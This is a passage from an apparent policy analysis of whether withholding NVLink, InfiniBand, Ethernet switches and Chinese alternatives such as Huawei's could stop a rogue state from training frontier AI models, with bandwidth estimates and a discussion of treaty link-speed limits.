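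Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, benefits less from the larger group than mixture-of-experts models do. In an older set of the same benchmarks, on 128 GPUs, the GB200 was 10% faster with one number format and the B200 was 8% faster with another. Tensor parallelism for this model used at most four GPUs in those tests, so it fit within an eight-GPU server.

Some of the loss depends on the software. In an earlier release, Nvidia spread the experts of GPT-OSS 120B over all 64 B200s, and each GPU processed 8,047 tokens per second. In the next release, it kept each set of experts on one eight-GPU server, and each GPU processed 13,722. The GB200's speed hardly changed between the two releases, so most of the apparent advantage of its larger NVLink group disappeared once the B200s' experts no longer had to communicate across the slower network.

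These figures come from Nvidia, which had more reason to tune its flagship cabinets than its other systems. On one Qwen3 model, its newer B300 servers were slower than its B200 servers, which suggests it did not tune every system equally well. An independent team might find a smaller gap.

A larger group also needs suitable software before it helps. Sul and colleagues found that existing mixture-of-experts software often ran poorly on the NVL72. Their replacement made training 1.41 times as fast on 512 GPUs in the same kind of cabinet. That gain is about as large as the one in the table's first row and needed no new hardware.

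Even Nvidia's best systems depend on a scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, to connect GPUs beyond the cabinet. Nvidia reports that each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed on DeepSeek-V3 when the company went from 256 GPUs (about four cabinets' worth) to 1,024 (about 14).

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's later V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained the model on 33 trillion tokens and no longer limited the number of servers a token could reach. New software processes the experts in small batches, sending tokens for one batch while the GPU calculates another. DeepSeek found that communication within a layer took less time than calculation, so all of it could happen while the GPU was calculating.

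The company also worked out how fast the links must be to hide the expert traffic completely. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An 800-gigabit port, which carries 100 gigabytes per second, could keep up with an accelerator performing 614 trillion operations per second. That is more than an H100 usually sustains in training, but Nvidia's engineers reached an average of 1,048 trillion on the GB200. NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second could keep up with about 5,500 trillion. By this formula, a haven would lose less from lacking NVLink if its GPUs were older.

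Researchers still train mixture-of-experts models on eight-GPU servers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training on B300 servers with eight GPUs each and one 800-gigabit InfiniBand connection per GPU. It warns against comparing its results directly with those from an NVL72, because many groups of GPUs that would fit inside that larger cabinet have to communicate over InfiniBand on these servers.

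Reinforcement learning puts a different load on the network. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Much of the time goes into writing the answers, and a GPU can be left with only a small batch when a few long answers are still running after the rest have finished. Short network delays then matter more, because the GPU has less to calculate while it waits for data.

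The available evidence shows that developers care about NVLink for reinforcement learning, but it does not measure what they would lose without it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on GB200 cabinets. Nvidia's software originally could not identify which GPUs shared a cabinet, so it could have split a group of experts between two cabinets unnoticed. The developers changed it to keep each group on NVLink. DeepSeek's new software for V4 made such delay-sensitive work up to 1.96 times as fast as strong conventional software did. The company tested its method on both Nvidia and Huawei accelerators, so the method doesn't depend on NVLink.

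### Running a finished model

A larger NVLink group could let a model answer one user much faster. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user if its experts communicated over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, compared with about 1,200 over the NVL72's links. These are theoretical limits, and DeepSeek had not tested the higher one.

The benefit is much less clear when an operator serves many users at once. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists results for DeepSeek's R1 model from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Dividing the totals by the number of GPUs gives about 6,750 tokens per second for each GB200 in a 72-GPU cabinet and 7,320 for each B200 in an eight-GPU server. The newer generation's figures are about 8,660 and 8,790. The smaller systems were slightly ahead both times, probably because the test measures total output and lets the operator process many requests together.

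DeepSeek's own service shows that experts can also work across servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the company spread them over 144 H800s in 18 servers, joined by 400-gigabit InfiniBand. Each GPU produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second.

Tensor parallelism works less well over the slower network. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) tested it on a supercomputer with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that adding GPUs across servers made a batch of requests take longer. A haven could avoid this by running a separate copy of a model that size on each server. It could probably serve large numbers of people without NVL72 cabinets, but each person might have to wait longer for an answer. The same delay would slow AI agents that have to finish one step before starting the next.

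### Can open standards replace NVLink?

Nvidia's competitors have their own scale-up networks. Sul and colleagues list AMD's Helios, Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trainium servers as systems that join large groups of accelerators. Huawei has a system that joins 384 accelerators. These companies also supply the links as part of the system, so a coalition would again gain little by withholding the links separately from the accelerators.

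UALink is an open standard that AMD and other companies support as an alternative to NVLink. DeepSeek called it an emerging protocol in 2025. By August 2026, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* listed it with NVLink as a type of link about ten times as fast as the data-centre network. That is little evidence about supply, and it is still unclear whether dedicated UALink switches are reaching customers in large numbers.

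Ethernet is further along, because the switch chips are already on sale. The Next Platform reported in 2025 that Broadcom claimed its Tomahawk 6 can join 512 accelerators into one group that shares memory, with each link running at 200 gigabits per second. To match the NVL72's bandwidth, every accelerator would need 36 such links. Connecting 72 accelerators this way would take six Tomahawk 6 chips, or 12 chips with half the capacity. Matching NVLink's short delays would be a separate problem.

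This would not help a haven with a stockpile of Nvidia GPUs, because their NVLink ports can't connect to an Ethernet switch. It could help a haven with accelerators designed for Ethernet, but then a refusal to sell Ethernet switch chips would affect the scale-up network too. At this speed, each accelerator uses 7.2 terabits per second of switching capacity, three times as much as it would in a two-tier scale-out network at 800 gigabits. If the coalition managed to limit the total switching capacity that reached the haven, the haven would probably build smaller scale-up groups and keep its switches for connecting them.

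## Can ordinary Ethernet replace InfiniBand for a large training run?

A haven that could not buy InfiniBand from Nvidia would have to connect its servers with Ethernet, but this alone would not prevent a large training run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet in 2024, and operators have since built much larger Ethernet clusters. A haven would lose more if it could get only old, slow Ethernet equipment, and Meta's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The rest of the evidence comes from operators' accounts of their own networks, a technical standard and one proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement.

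### How Ethernet does InfiniBand's work

InfiniBand suits training partly because it almost never loses data. An InfiniBand switch sends a packet only when the next device has reported that it has room. An ordinary Ethernet switch sends packets without checking for room, and drops packets when its own memory is full.

RoCE took over InfiniBand's way of moving data almost unchanged, so it is also designed for every packet to arrive, and in the right order (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*). To prevent losses, RoCE networks use priority flow control (PFC), which lets a switch that is running out of memory signal its neighbour to pause. The pause also delays packets bound for other destinations, and it can spread backwards through the network. If a packet is still lost, standard RoCE resends it and every packet that followed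 it.

Hoefler and his co-authors wrote the Ultra Ethernet specification, a newer standard from a consortium of more than 100 companies. The standard tolerates lost packets. The receiving network card writes each packet to memory as it arrives, in any order, and the sender resends only the missing ones. Some switches can speed this up by trimming packets they would otherwise drop. They cut off the data and forward only the header, so the receiver can immediately request what is missing.

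InfiniBand also has shorter delays than Ethernet, as DeepSeek's measurements showed, and Meta's Ethernet network was particularly slow. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports a round trip of 22 microseconds on the idle network, while Nvidia's communication software was designed for less than 10. Meta made up for some of this by sending larger messages and keeping more data in transit. Such delays matter little in a gradient exchange that takes hundreds of milliseconds.

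Some InfiniBand switches add up gradients in transit. Without this feature, GPUs usually pass partial sums around in a ring, and each sends almost twice as much data. Standard RoCE leaves the adding to the GPUs. Ultra Ethernet doesn't require switches to do it either, though one of its delivery modes is simple enough for switches that do. *EPIC* (2026) is one of several research projects on bringing the feature to Ethernet. A haven without it could still train models, but its network would carry up to twice as much gradient traffic.

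### Why large flows collide

InfiniBand switches can also send packets along whichever path is least busy. Ethernet switches traditionally use equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP), which ignores how busy the paths are. The switch applies a mathematical function (a hash) to a packet's addresses and port numbers and uses the result to pick one of several equally short paths. All the packets in one flow take the same path, so they stay in order.

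This works well in an ordinary data centre, where thousands of small flows spread out fairly evenly. A training job has a few very large flows, and two that land on the same link each get half its speed. Hoefler and colleagues put the chance that two flows share a path at 25% when there are four paths. With 16 paths, it is 6.25%. If 16 flows are assigned at random to 16 paths, the chance that none collide is about one in 900,000. Since the GPUs wait for the slowest transfer, a single collision can delay the whole group.

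Like OpenAI's MRC, Ultra Ethernet avoids lasting collisions by using many paths for each transfer. The sending card changes one number in the header, the entropy value, and the hash then picks a new path. Two packets may still collide on one link, but the next ones probably won't, and the switch's memory can hold the excess until the link can send it.

The sender must also control how fast it sends. Ultra Ethernet switches mark packets when a queue builds up, and the sender adjusts its speed using these marks and the round-trip time. A mark with a long round trip means that the network is congested, so the sender slows down sharply. If there is no mark and the round trip is short, it speeds up. A receiver can also allocate its own capacity, for example by giving four simultaneous senders a quarter each.

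This design is useful to a haven mainly because the switches only have to support ECMP and congestion marks, while trimming is optional. Meta (2026) designed its own protocol, MetaRoCE, on the same principle and says every switch already has both required functions. Meta reports that in a test on 64 servers with AMD GPUs, MetaRoCE kept about 86% of its throughput when 1% of packets were lost. However, Meta was testing its own design, and the cluster was small.

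An old switch could therefore work in a fairly modern network, but the network cards would have to be new or programmable. Meta planned to publish the MetaRoCE specification in October 2026, along with a software version that needs no special hardware. A haven could read both, but the software version would probably be too slow for a large training run. So withholding advanced network cards might hinder a haven more than withholding switches that support these protocols.

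### How Meta tuned its network

Meta built its first large clusters without any of these newer protocols, and needed several attempts to get good performance from standard RoCE.

Plain ECMP performed poorly. Even in a simulation with 1,000 flows on 16 links, the busiest link carried over 20% more flows than average, and real jobs had as few as four flows per GPU. Meta then assigned fixed paths based on the data's destination. That worked if a job filled whole racks and nothing broke, but otherwise training could run more than 30% slower. As a stopgap, Meta doubled the capacity between its leaf and spine switches, which was expensive.

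A cheaper solution was to split the traffic from one network card to another into several flows and change the hash to distinguish them. In a test of all-reduce, the exchange that adds up gradients, this was up to 40% faster than plain ECMP. Meta also built a central controller that chose paths every 30 seconds or so. It was another 5–10% faster in tests but did worse when several links failed, which happened more often than Meta had expected. Meta left the controller out of its largest clusters because it was too complicated to run at that size.

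Congestion control was just as difficult. The usual method for RoCE slows senders when switches mark their packets, but Meta could not find settings that helped much and turned it off in its 400-gigabit networks. Instead, the receiving server's software must give permission before a sender transmits, and spine switches with large memories absorb sudden bursts. Gangidi and colleagues report that tuning the network and the communication software together more than doubled performance in many cases.

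Faults could be hard to find. In one cluster, performance fell because a new software version in the spine switches increased their delay. In another, switches dropped packets because their software relied on an outdated assumption about memory size. This caused trouble only after Meta introduced faster GPUs and more aggressive network card firmware. A haven would need engineers who could solve such problems, but they could start from Meta's published methods.

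### Meta's two clusters

In March 2024, Meta (2024) announced two clusters with 24,576 H100s each. One used Ethernet with RoCE, running on Arista 7800 switches and two open-design rack switches, the Wedge400 and Minipack2. The other used Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand. Both clusters connected their GPUs at 400 gigabits per second.

Meta (2024) explained in June that it had built both a RoCE cluster and an InfiniBand cluster because neither network was an obvious choice. Its largest previous RoCE cluster had only 4,000 GPUs. Its InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000, but they were not closely connected to the rest of its systems. Meta trained Llama 3 models on both new clusters and used the RoCE one for the largest model. It said that, after tuning, the two gave "equivalent performance" for these jobs.

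Before Meta tuned its large clusters, their communication ran at 10% to 90% of the ideal speed, while small clusters exceeded 90% from the start. The large clusters also exceeded 90% after Meta changed how it placed jobs, routed traffic and exchanged data.

Meta did not give run times for the same model on both networks, so the comparison relies on Meta's own account. The comparison is more favourable to Ethernet than it first appears, because only the InfiniBand cluster had full bandwidth throughout. The RoCE network had 7:1 oversubscription between pods of 3,072 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

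The lower bandwidth between pods need not have slowed training. A copy of the largest model took up 128 GPUs, so a pod could hold 24 copies. If the copies pass gradients around a ring, only one in 24 has to send its data to another pod. This requires one twenty-fourth of the full bandwidth, and the links between pods had one seventh, more than three times as much.

Two years ago, an Ethernet network was reliable enough to train the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 GPUs. The training used 38–43% of the GPUs' peak speed. Over one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, GPU problems caused 58.7%, switches and cables caused 35 (8.4%), and network cards caused seven. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

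Network problems can also slow a job without stopping it. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that they slow 40–50% of large language model training jobs, by 15–35% on average.

### Larger Ethernet clusters

Operators have since used Ethernet at a much larger scale. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta network that can combine hundreds of thousands of GPUs in nearby buildings into one RoCE network. Rack switches connect to cluster switches, and aggregation switches connect the resulting groups of racks. Meta reduced oversubscription between groups from 7:1 in the Llama 3 cluster to 2.8:1, which gives each GPU more bandwidth for traffic between groups. Delays still grow with distance. They are 7 times as long between racks in one group as within a rack, 15 times as long between groups and 30 times as long between buildings.

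By August 2026, Meta said it had scaled up Ethernet clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centres and regions. OpenAI also ran a 50,000-GPU job over Ethernet, using 51.2-terabit switches.

### Two meanings of "commodity Ethernet"

Meta says that MetaRoCE runs on "commodity Ethernet", meaning standard switches that several companies sell. The Next Platform reported in 2025 that all the big AI companies wanted to leave InfiniBand because Nvidia controls it. Ethernet gives them a choice of suppliers, but it would not give a haven the same freedom, because the newest switches for AI mostly use chips from the same four American companies.

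"Ordinary Ethernet" can also mean older equipment, at 100 to 400 gigabits per port, which is already in data centres worldwide and is often resold. Ordinary companies have been slow to move from 10-gigabit to 100-gigabit Ethernet, so 100-gigabit switches are still useful to them and sellers have little reason to find an order suspicious. A haven would probably use this older equipment if the coalition cut off new switches.

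### How much slower would old equipment be?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, for example, used 16,384 GPUs for most of training. Together they held 128 copies of the model and processed about 16.8 million tokens per step. Each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, so at six operations per parameter per token, a step took about 6.2 seconds.

Each GPU held 1/128 of its copy of the model, or about 3.16 billion parameters. At every step, it exchanged gradients at four bytes per parameter. Assuming it then collected the updated parameters at two bytes each, it sent about 18.8 gigabytes per step and received the same amount. If this traffic were spread evenly over the whole step, the GPU would need only about a 24-gigabit-per-second link.

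The GPU cannot send a layer's gradients until the last sequence has passed back through that layer, because each copy of the model processes 16 sequences of text per step and adds up their gradients first. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic. In a simple schedule, the GPU has about 0.26 seconds to send gradients while it is still calculating, and about 0.13 seconds to collect parameters during the first sequence's forward pass.

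The table shows the effect of link speed if the network reaches its full speed and traffic within each layer stays on NVLink.

| Link speed per GPU (Gb/s) | Time for the exchange (s) | Step with no overlap (s) | Step with simple overlap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.19 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 0.38 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

With the simple schedule, 400 gigabits is just enough to hide the whole exchange, so 800 gigabits would bring no further gain. At 100 gigabits, the step takes 18% longer. A better schedule could hide more of the exchange, because some layers finish early and pipeline parallelism sometimes leaves GPUs idle.

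Pipeline parallelism also sends data between servers. If the eight GPUs in a server share the work of sending it, this adds between 1.1 and 8.6 gigabytes per GPU per step for this model, depending on how finely the operator divides the layers. In the worst case, with 8.6 gigabytes and no overlap, a step at 100 gigabits would take 8.4 seconds, 35% longer than Meta's.

A 60-day run would therefore take about 71 days with the simple schedule and 81 in the worst case. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, 18,478 GPUs would cost about $53 million for 60 days. The 11 extra days would add about $10 million, a fairly small price for a government that badly wants the model.

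The slower links would also require much less switching capacity. At 100 gigabits per GPU, a cluster of this size would need about 2,890 switches of 3.2 terabits in eight planes, instead of 25,400 at 400 gigabits per GPU. A coalition that restricted every switch larger than those an ordinary company uses might still fail to prevent the training run.

### When the fallback gets worse

The same calculation works for other clusters. With six bytes and six operations per parameter, the size of the model cancels out:

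- Exchange time ÷ computing time = F ÷ (W × t)

F is the number of operations each GPU performs per second, W is its network bandwidth in bytes per second, and t is the number of tokens each copy of the model processes per step. Training this way requires faster links if the GPUs are faster, or if there are more copies of the model and the total number of tokens per step stays the same. Increasing only the model's size does not require faster links.

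Suppose an operator trained Llama 3.1 405B on six times as many H100s, or 98,304, with the same 16.8 million tokens per step. Each step would need about one second of computing, but the exchange would still take 1.5 seconds at 100 gigabits. If the two did not overlap, the step would take about 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds at 400 gigabits. The operator could reduce the loss by processing more tokens per step, but beyond some point the model would learn less from each token. Old equipment would therefore be a bigger handicap for a haven that wanted a very large cluster or a very short run.

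Slower links would also delay training more if the model were a mixture of experts spread over several servers. The DeepSeek-V3 exchange that takes 14 milliseconds per layer at 400 gigabits per second would take about 56 milliseconds at 100 gigabits per second, while the arithmetic takes about 13 milliseconds. The haven would have to keep most of this traffic inside each server or choose a different model design.

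Poor tuning could reduce performance as much as slow links. A 400-gigabit network that reaches only a quarter of its speed is no better for this exchange than a 100-gigabit one running at full speed, and some of Meta's traffic ran slower than that before the company tuned its clusters. A badly tuned 100-gigabit network would perform worse than anything in that row of the table.

Published measurements fit the calculation reasonably well, though they come from fast networks. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same number of tokens per step, each GPU's speed fell 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second. Under the formula, the exchange would have grown from about 3% of computing time to 6%. The network can therefore explain at most part of the drop, and Meta attributed the drop to the smaller amount of work per copy.

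*MegaScale* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. With the batch size fixed, going from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs reduced the share of their peak speed that the GPUs reached from 59.1% to 55.2%. In a test with 256 GPUs, overlapping communication with calculation raised that share by 6.2 percentage points. The overlapped communication included communication within layers, so the gain probably overstates how much the gradient exchange alone would slow training.

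Bonato and colleagues' simulations are less reassuring, because the running time of their 70-billion-parameter Llama model depended heavily on bandwidth. The 18% estimate applies to one model trained in a particular way, and confirming it would require a real run at 100 gigabits per second.

### Link limits as a treaty measure

The calculation also shows how slow links would have to be to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes much stricter limits on link speed as a way for countries to check each other's data centres. These limits would let a group of chips run finished models but make its links to other groups too slow for a shared training run.

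In one example, 128 H100s form a pod with fast internal links, for instance 400 gigabits per second. Links to other pods may carry only 1 megabit per second, 400,000 times less. Inspectors and security cameras would check the equipment without seeing the operator's code or data.

This could work because running a model requires very little communication with the outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod running Llama 3.1 405B takes in at most about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token. If the same pod took part in training, it would have to send about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much. Per GPU, this is a third of the average in the calculation above, because Scher and Thiergart count two bytes per parameter instead of six.

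They then consider better training methods. If pods exchanged gradients 100 times less often and compressed them by a factor of 100, each pod would need only about 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still make such a run about 100 times slower, while leaving enough bandwidth for text to go in and out. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would need permission to switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

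Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years, but they concede several weaknesses:

- Pipeline parallelism sends less data than a full exchange of gradients. By their estimate, the gap between training and ordinary use then shrinks from 1.5 million times to about 1,000. The limit would still hold such a run to roughly 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with strong compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.
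- A pod could communicate secretly, for example by radio. A link of 500 megabits per second, about as fast as a 5G phone, might be enough for distributed training, so inspectors might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.
- Models that produce images or video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows.
- Future training might consist mostly of running models to produce data for other models to learn from. The limit would hardly slow that part.
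- A country that left the agreement could restore the fast links easily.

Training methods that need little communication weaken any limit on networking hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite a small model that performed about as well with 500 times fewer exchanges. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) presents INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training by a community, so the approach has already moved beyond small experiments.

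The coalition could impose these limits on its own members, but a haven would not let the inspectors in. The coalition would have to slow the haven's links by withholding equipment, and ordinary Ethernet is far too fast for that to work. Even basic office equipment can provide 1 gigabit per second per GPU. At that speed, the gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 150 seconds, and each training step would take about 25 times as long as Meta's. To hold a haven to that speed, the coalition would have to keep out almost every modern data-centre switch. The limit in Scher and Thiergart's example is 1,000 times lower still, and it applies to a whole pod of 128 GPUs.

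## Could Huawei and other Chinese makers supply a haven?

Keeping modern switches out of a haven would also depend on China. Huawei offers Ethernet switches with as much capacity as the largest American switch chips, and it has shipped more than 1,000 large AI systems that run on its own scale-up network. Huawei can make switches in quantity more easily than accelerators, so if Beijing allowed the sales, it could probably supply the network for a haven that already had accelerators. Most of the evidence comes from Huawei's announcements and engineering papers, along with trade journalism and one outside analysis. No government has had to decide whether to sell to a haven, so any forecast of Beijing's decision is a judgement.

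### Huawei's Ethernet switches

At a trade show in Barcelona in March 2026, Huawei (2026) presented four Ethernet switches for AI data centres.

| Switch | Ports | Total capacity (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| XH9230, liquid-cooled | 128 at 400 Gb/s | 51.2 |
| XH9320 | 64 at 800 Gb/s | 51.2 |
| XH9330 | 128 at 800 Gb/s | 102.4 |
| XH16800, modular | Up to 768 at 800 Gb/s | 614.4 |

The first three have a fixed number of ports. The modular switch is a large chassis, and its owner adds ports by inserting more cards.

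The XH9330 has the same capacity as a Tomahawk 6, which Broadcom began shipping in volume at about the same time. This doesn't necessarily contradict The Next Platform's forecast that Huawei would be the last to reach that level, because the forecast was about single chips and a switch can contain several. Huawei didn't name the chips in its announcement or say how many the switch contains. The XH9330 needs six chips if Huawei's best has a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, or 12 if its best has 25.6. By the same arithmetic, the modular switch would need about 36 or 72.

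Huawei may not have designed all the chips in its switches. Its CloudEngine 16800, a modular switch from January 2019, had 768 ports at 400 gigabits per second. According to Converge Digest's *AvidThink* (2019), the analyst Roy Chua found that it was based on Broadcom chips. Each of Huawei's cards had 48 ports, and the largest Broadcom chip of the time could serve 32 at that speed, so every card would have needed at least two chips.

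Huawei can no longer buy freely from Broadcom, because the United States put it on the Entity List later that year. The chip in a switch with a single 51.2-terabit chip can't have come from a stockpile built up before then, since Broadcom only launched its own in August 2022. Most likely, Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, designed the chips and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. The 7-nanometre process SMIC was using in 2025 should be good enough for a fairly large switch chip, because Broadcom used a 7-nanometre process for its 25.6-terabit generation.

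Huawei sells data-centre equipment abroad. Customers from Asia and Europe, including the French supermarket chain Auchan and the Turkish bank İşbank, spoke at its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026). That doesn't show which switches they bought, or whether Huawei has delivered its largest models outside China. But a haven would not need the largest models, since 192 of the 51.2-terabit switches are enough to connect 8,192 accelerators.

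### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei also has its own alternative to NVLink, called UnifiedBus. Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, said in a September 2025 speech that Huawei developed it because it cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes and so tries to make up for weaker accelerators by connecting more of them (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*).

The first large product of this kind joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 and rents it through its cloud service as CloudMatrix 384. The Chinese industry calls such a system a supernode, meaning a large group of accelerators joined by one scale-up network.

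*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei's engineers, describes the system, which fills 16 cabinets, 12 for computing and four for switches. Each of its 48 servers has eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven UnifiedBus switch chips. Another 112 switch chips in the switch cabinets connect the servers, bringing the total to 448 switch chips. The accelerators can communicate at full speed across the whole system. The engineers report that when data has to leave a server, bandwidth falls by less than 3% and the delay grows by less than a microsecond.

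Xu said that Huawei's next accelerator would have an interconnect bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C. This implies about 800 gigabytes per second for the 910C, several times the bandwidth of its ordinary Ethernet connection (*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025)). A GPU in an NVL72 cabinet has more than twice the 910C's bandwidth over NVLink, but NVLink connects only 72 GPUs there.

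Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025 and found that a single Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's GPU. With more than five times as many accelerators, the whole Huawei system has almost twice the computing power of an NVL72 and 3.6 times the memory. It also uses 4.1 times the electricity, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues thought this mattered little in China, where electricity is plentiful. A smaller country might find it harder to provide the power.

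All the links are optical, and one system needs 6,912 transceivers at 400 gigabits each, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia abandoned its own 256-GPU system partly because it needed so many transceivers.

The layout also allows a rough estimate of the capacity of Huawei's switch chips. If the 800 gigabytes per second counts both directions, as Nvidia's figures do, the eight accelerators in a server can together send 3,200 gigabytes per second. That traffic leaves the server over 112 links, so each link carries about 230 gigabits per second. Each chip in the switch cabinets has 48 ports of that speed, which gives it a capacity of about 11 terabits per second.

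This is close to 12.8 terabits, the capacity of chips three generations behind the best American ones. Even with those chips, a cluster for the 60-day Llama 3.1 405B run would cost at most about a fifth more.

### What ships and what Huawei has only announced

Huawei's newer systems are much larger on paper. The table shows where each of them stood in September 2026.

| System | Accelerators | Status |
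|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | Up to 384 Ascend 910C | More than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 Ascend 950 | In large-scale commercial use, according to Huawei |
| Atlas 960E | Up to 4,096 Ascend 960 | Launched, but the first Ascend 960 chips are due in early 2027 |
| Clusters of Ascend 960 supernodes | Up to 512,000, or 1 million with a different layout | Design limit |

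The first row is the best established. Xu put the number at more than 300 systems in 2025, and a year later Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express's *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) attributes the same sales to the Atlas 950, which is less plausible because Huawei did not plan to release that system until the last quarter of 2026.

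If all 1,000 were full-size, they would contain about 448,000 UnifiedBus switch chips. Some were probably smaller, since Xu described 384 accelerators as the maximum, but even a fraction of 448,000 chips would show that Huawei can obtain them in large quantities.

The Atlas 950's deployment is less certain. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats Huawei's claim that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale use. The report doesn't show that any customer has a system with all 8,192 accelerators.

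Huawei launched the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 accelerators, on 17 September 2026. In 2025, Xu had described a 960 system with up to 15,488 for the end of 2027. The launched version is smaller, but its chips should arrive sooner. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Huawei brought the first of them forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027.

The new system also depends on a new optical part. Huawei (2026) says 5,500 of its Hi-ONE units, which sit next to the chips, replace 48,000 separate transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts. At the launch, the company described Hi-ONE as mass-produced. TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that six days earlier, the company had said the part was still in development and that volume production would depend on suppliers and manufacturing.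 Large-scale deliveries may therefore take longer than the launch suggested.

Customers can join several supernodes with either UnifiedBus or RoCE. A two-tier network with four planes can connect up to 512,000 accelerators, according to *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch. If that is a full fat tree, each switch needs just over 1,000 ports, and a 102.4-terabit switch has 1,024 ports at 100 gigabits each. Telecompaper's *Huawei introduces updated Stellar AI Network offering and NPO brand* (2026) reports that Huawei launched the SF9300, a new switch in its UnifiedBus range, at the same conference. The SF9300 also uses a two-tier design with planes, but a switch of that size could again contain several smaller chips.

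Huawei published the technical specifications of UnifiedBus 2.0 in 2025 and invited other companies to build products with it. A coalition could not take the specifications back. A haven's engineers could read them but would still need a foundry to make the chips.

### A design with fewer large switches

Huawei's engineers have also looked for ways to avoid large switches. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cabinet with 64 accelerators on eight boards. Cables connect each accelerator directly to the other seven on its board and to its counterparts on the other boards, and the accelerators forward traffic for one another. Direct links also join 16 cabinets into a group of 1,024 accelerators. Large switches are needed only to connect these groups.

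The design works because most of the traffic in training is local. Liao and colleagues found that in a model with 2 trillion parameters, about 97% of the traffic came from splitting layers and long texts among accelerators, which can stay close together. Less than 2% came from pooling gradients between copies of the model.

Huawei's engineers calculate that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a full fat tree, and that training on it is at most 7% slower. These results come from Huawei's own simulations, which the engineers checked against prototype hardware. The design also needs many small switches, 72 in each cabinet.

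This design weakens the idea that large clusters need large switch chips. But a haven could not use it to connect a stockpile of Nvidia GPUs, because it requires accelerators with UnifiedBus links and built-in routing. The haven would have to buy the accelerators from Huawei too.

### Other Chinese makers

Huawei is the only Chinese company with good public evidence of making large switch chips in quantity. Centec, a mainland Chinese company founded in 2005, also designs its own switch chips. *Centec*, an old and undated profile, describes it as a small company that does not try to offer the fastest chips. Centec presented itself as a second source for types of chip that had already reached the mass market. When the profile was written, its 6.4-terabit chip was still to come.

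The company may have developed much better chips since then. But even a 6.4-terabit chip would be useful to a haven that accepted slower links. At 100 gigabits per accelerator, about 1,440 such chips could connect the 18,478 H100s for the Llama run, which would then take about 18% longer.

ZTE and H3C are two other large Chinese makers of network equipment. It is unclear how large a switch either could build without foreign chips. A switch sold under a Chinese brand may contain a foreign chip, as Huawei's Broadcom-based model of 2019 did.

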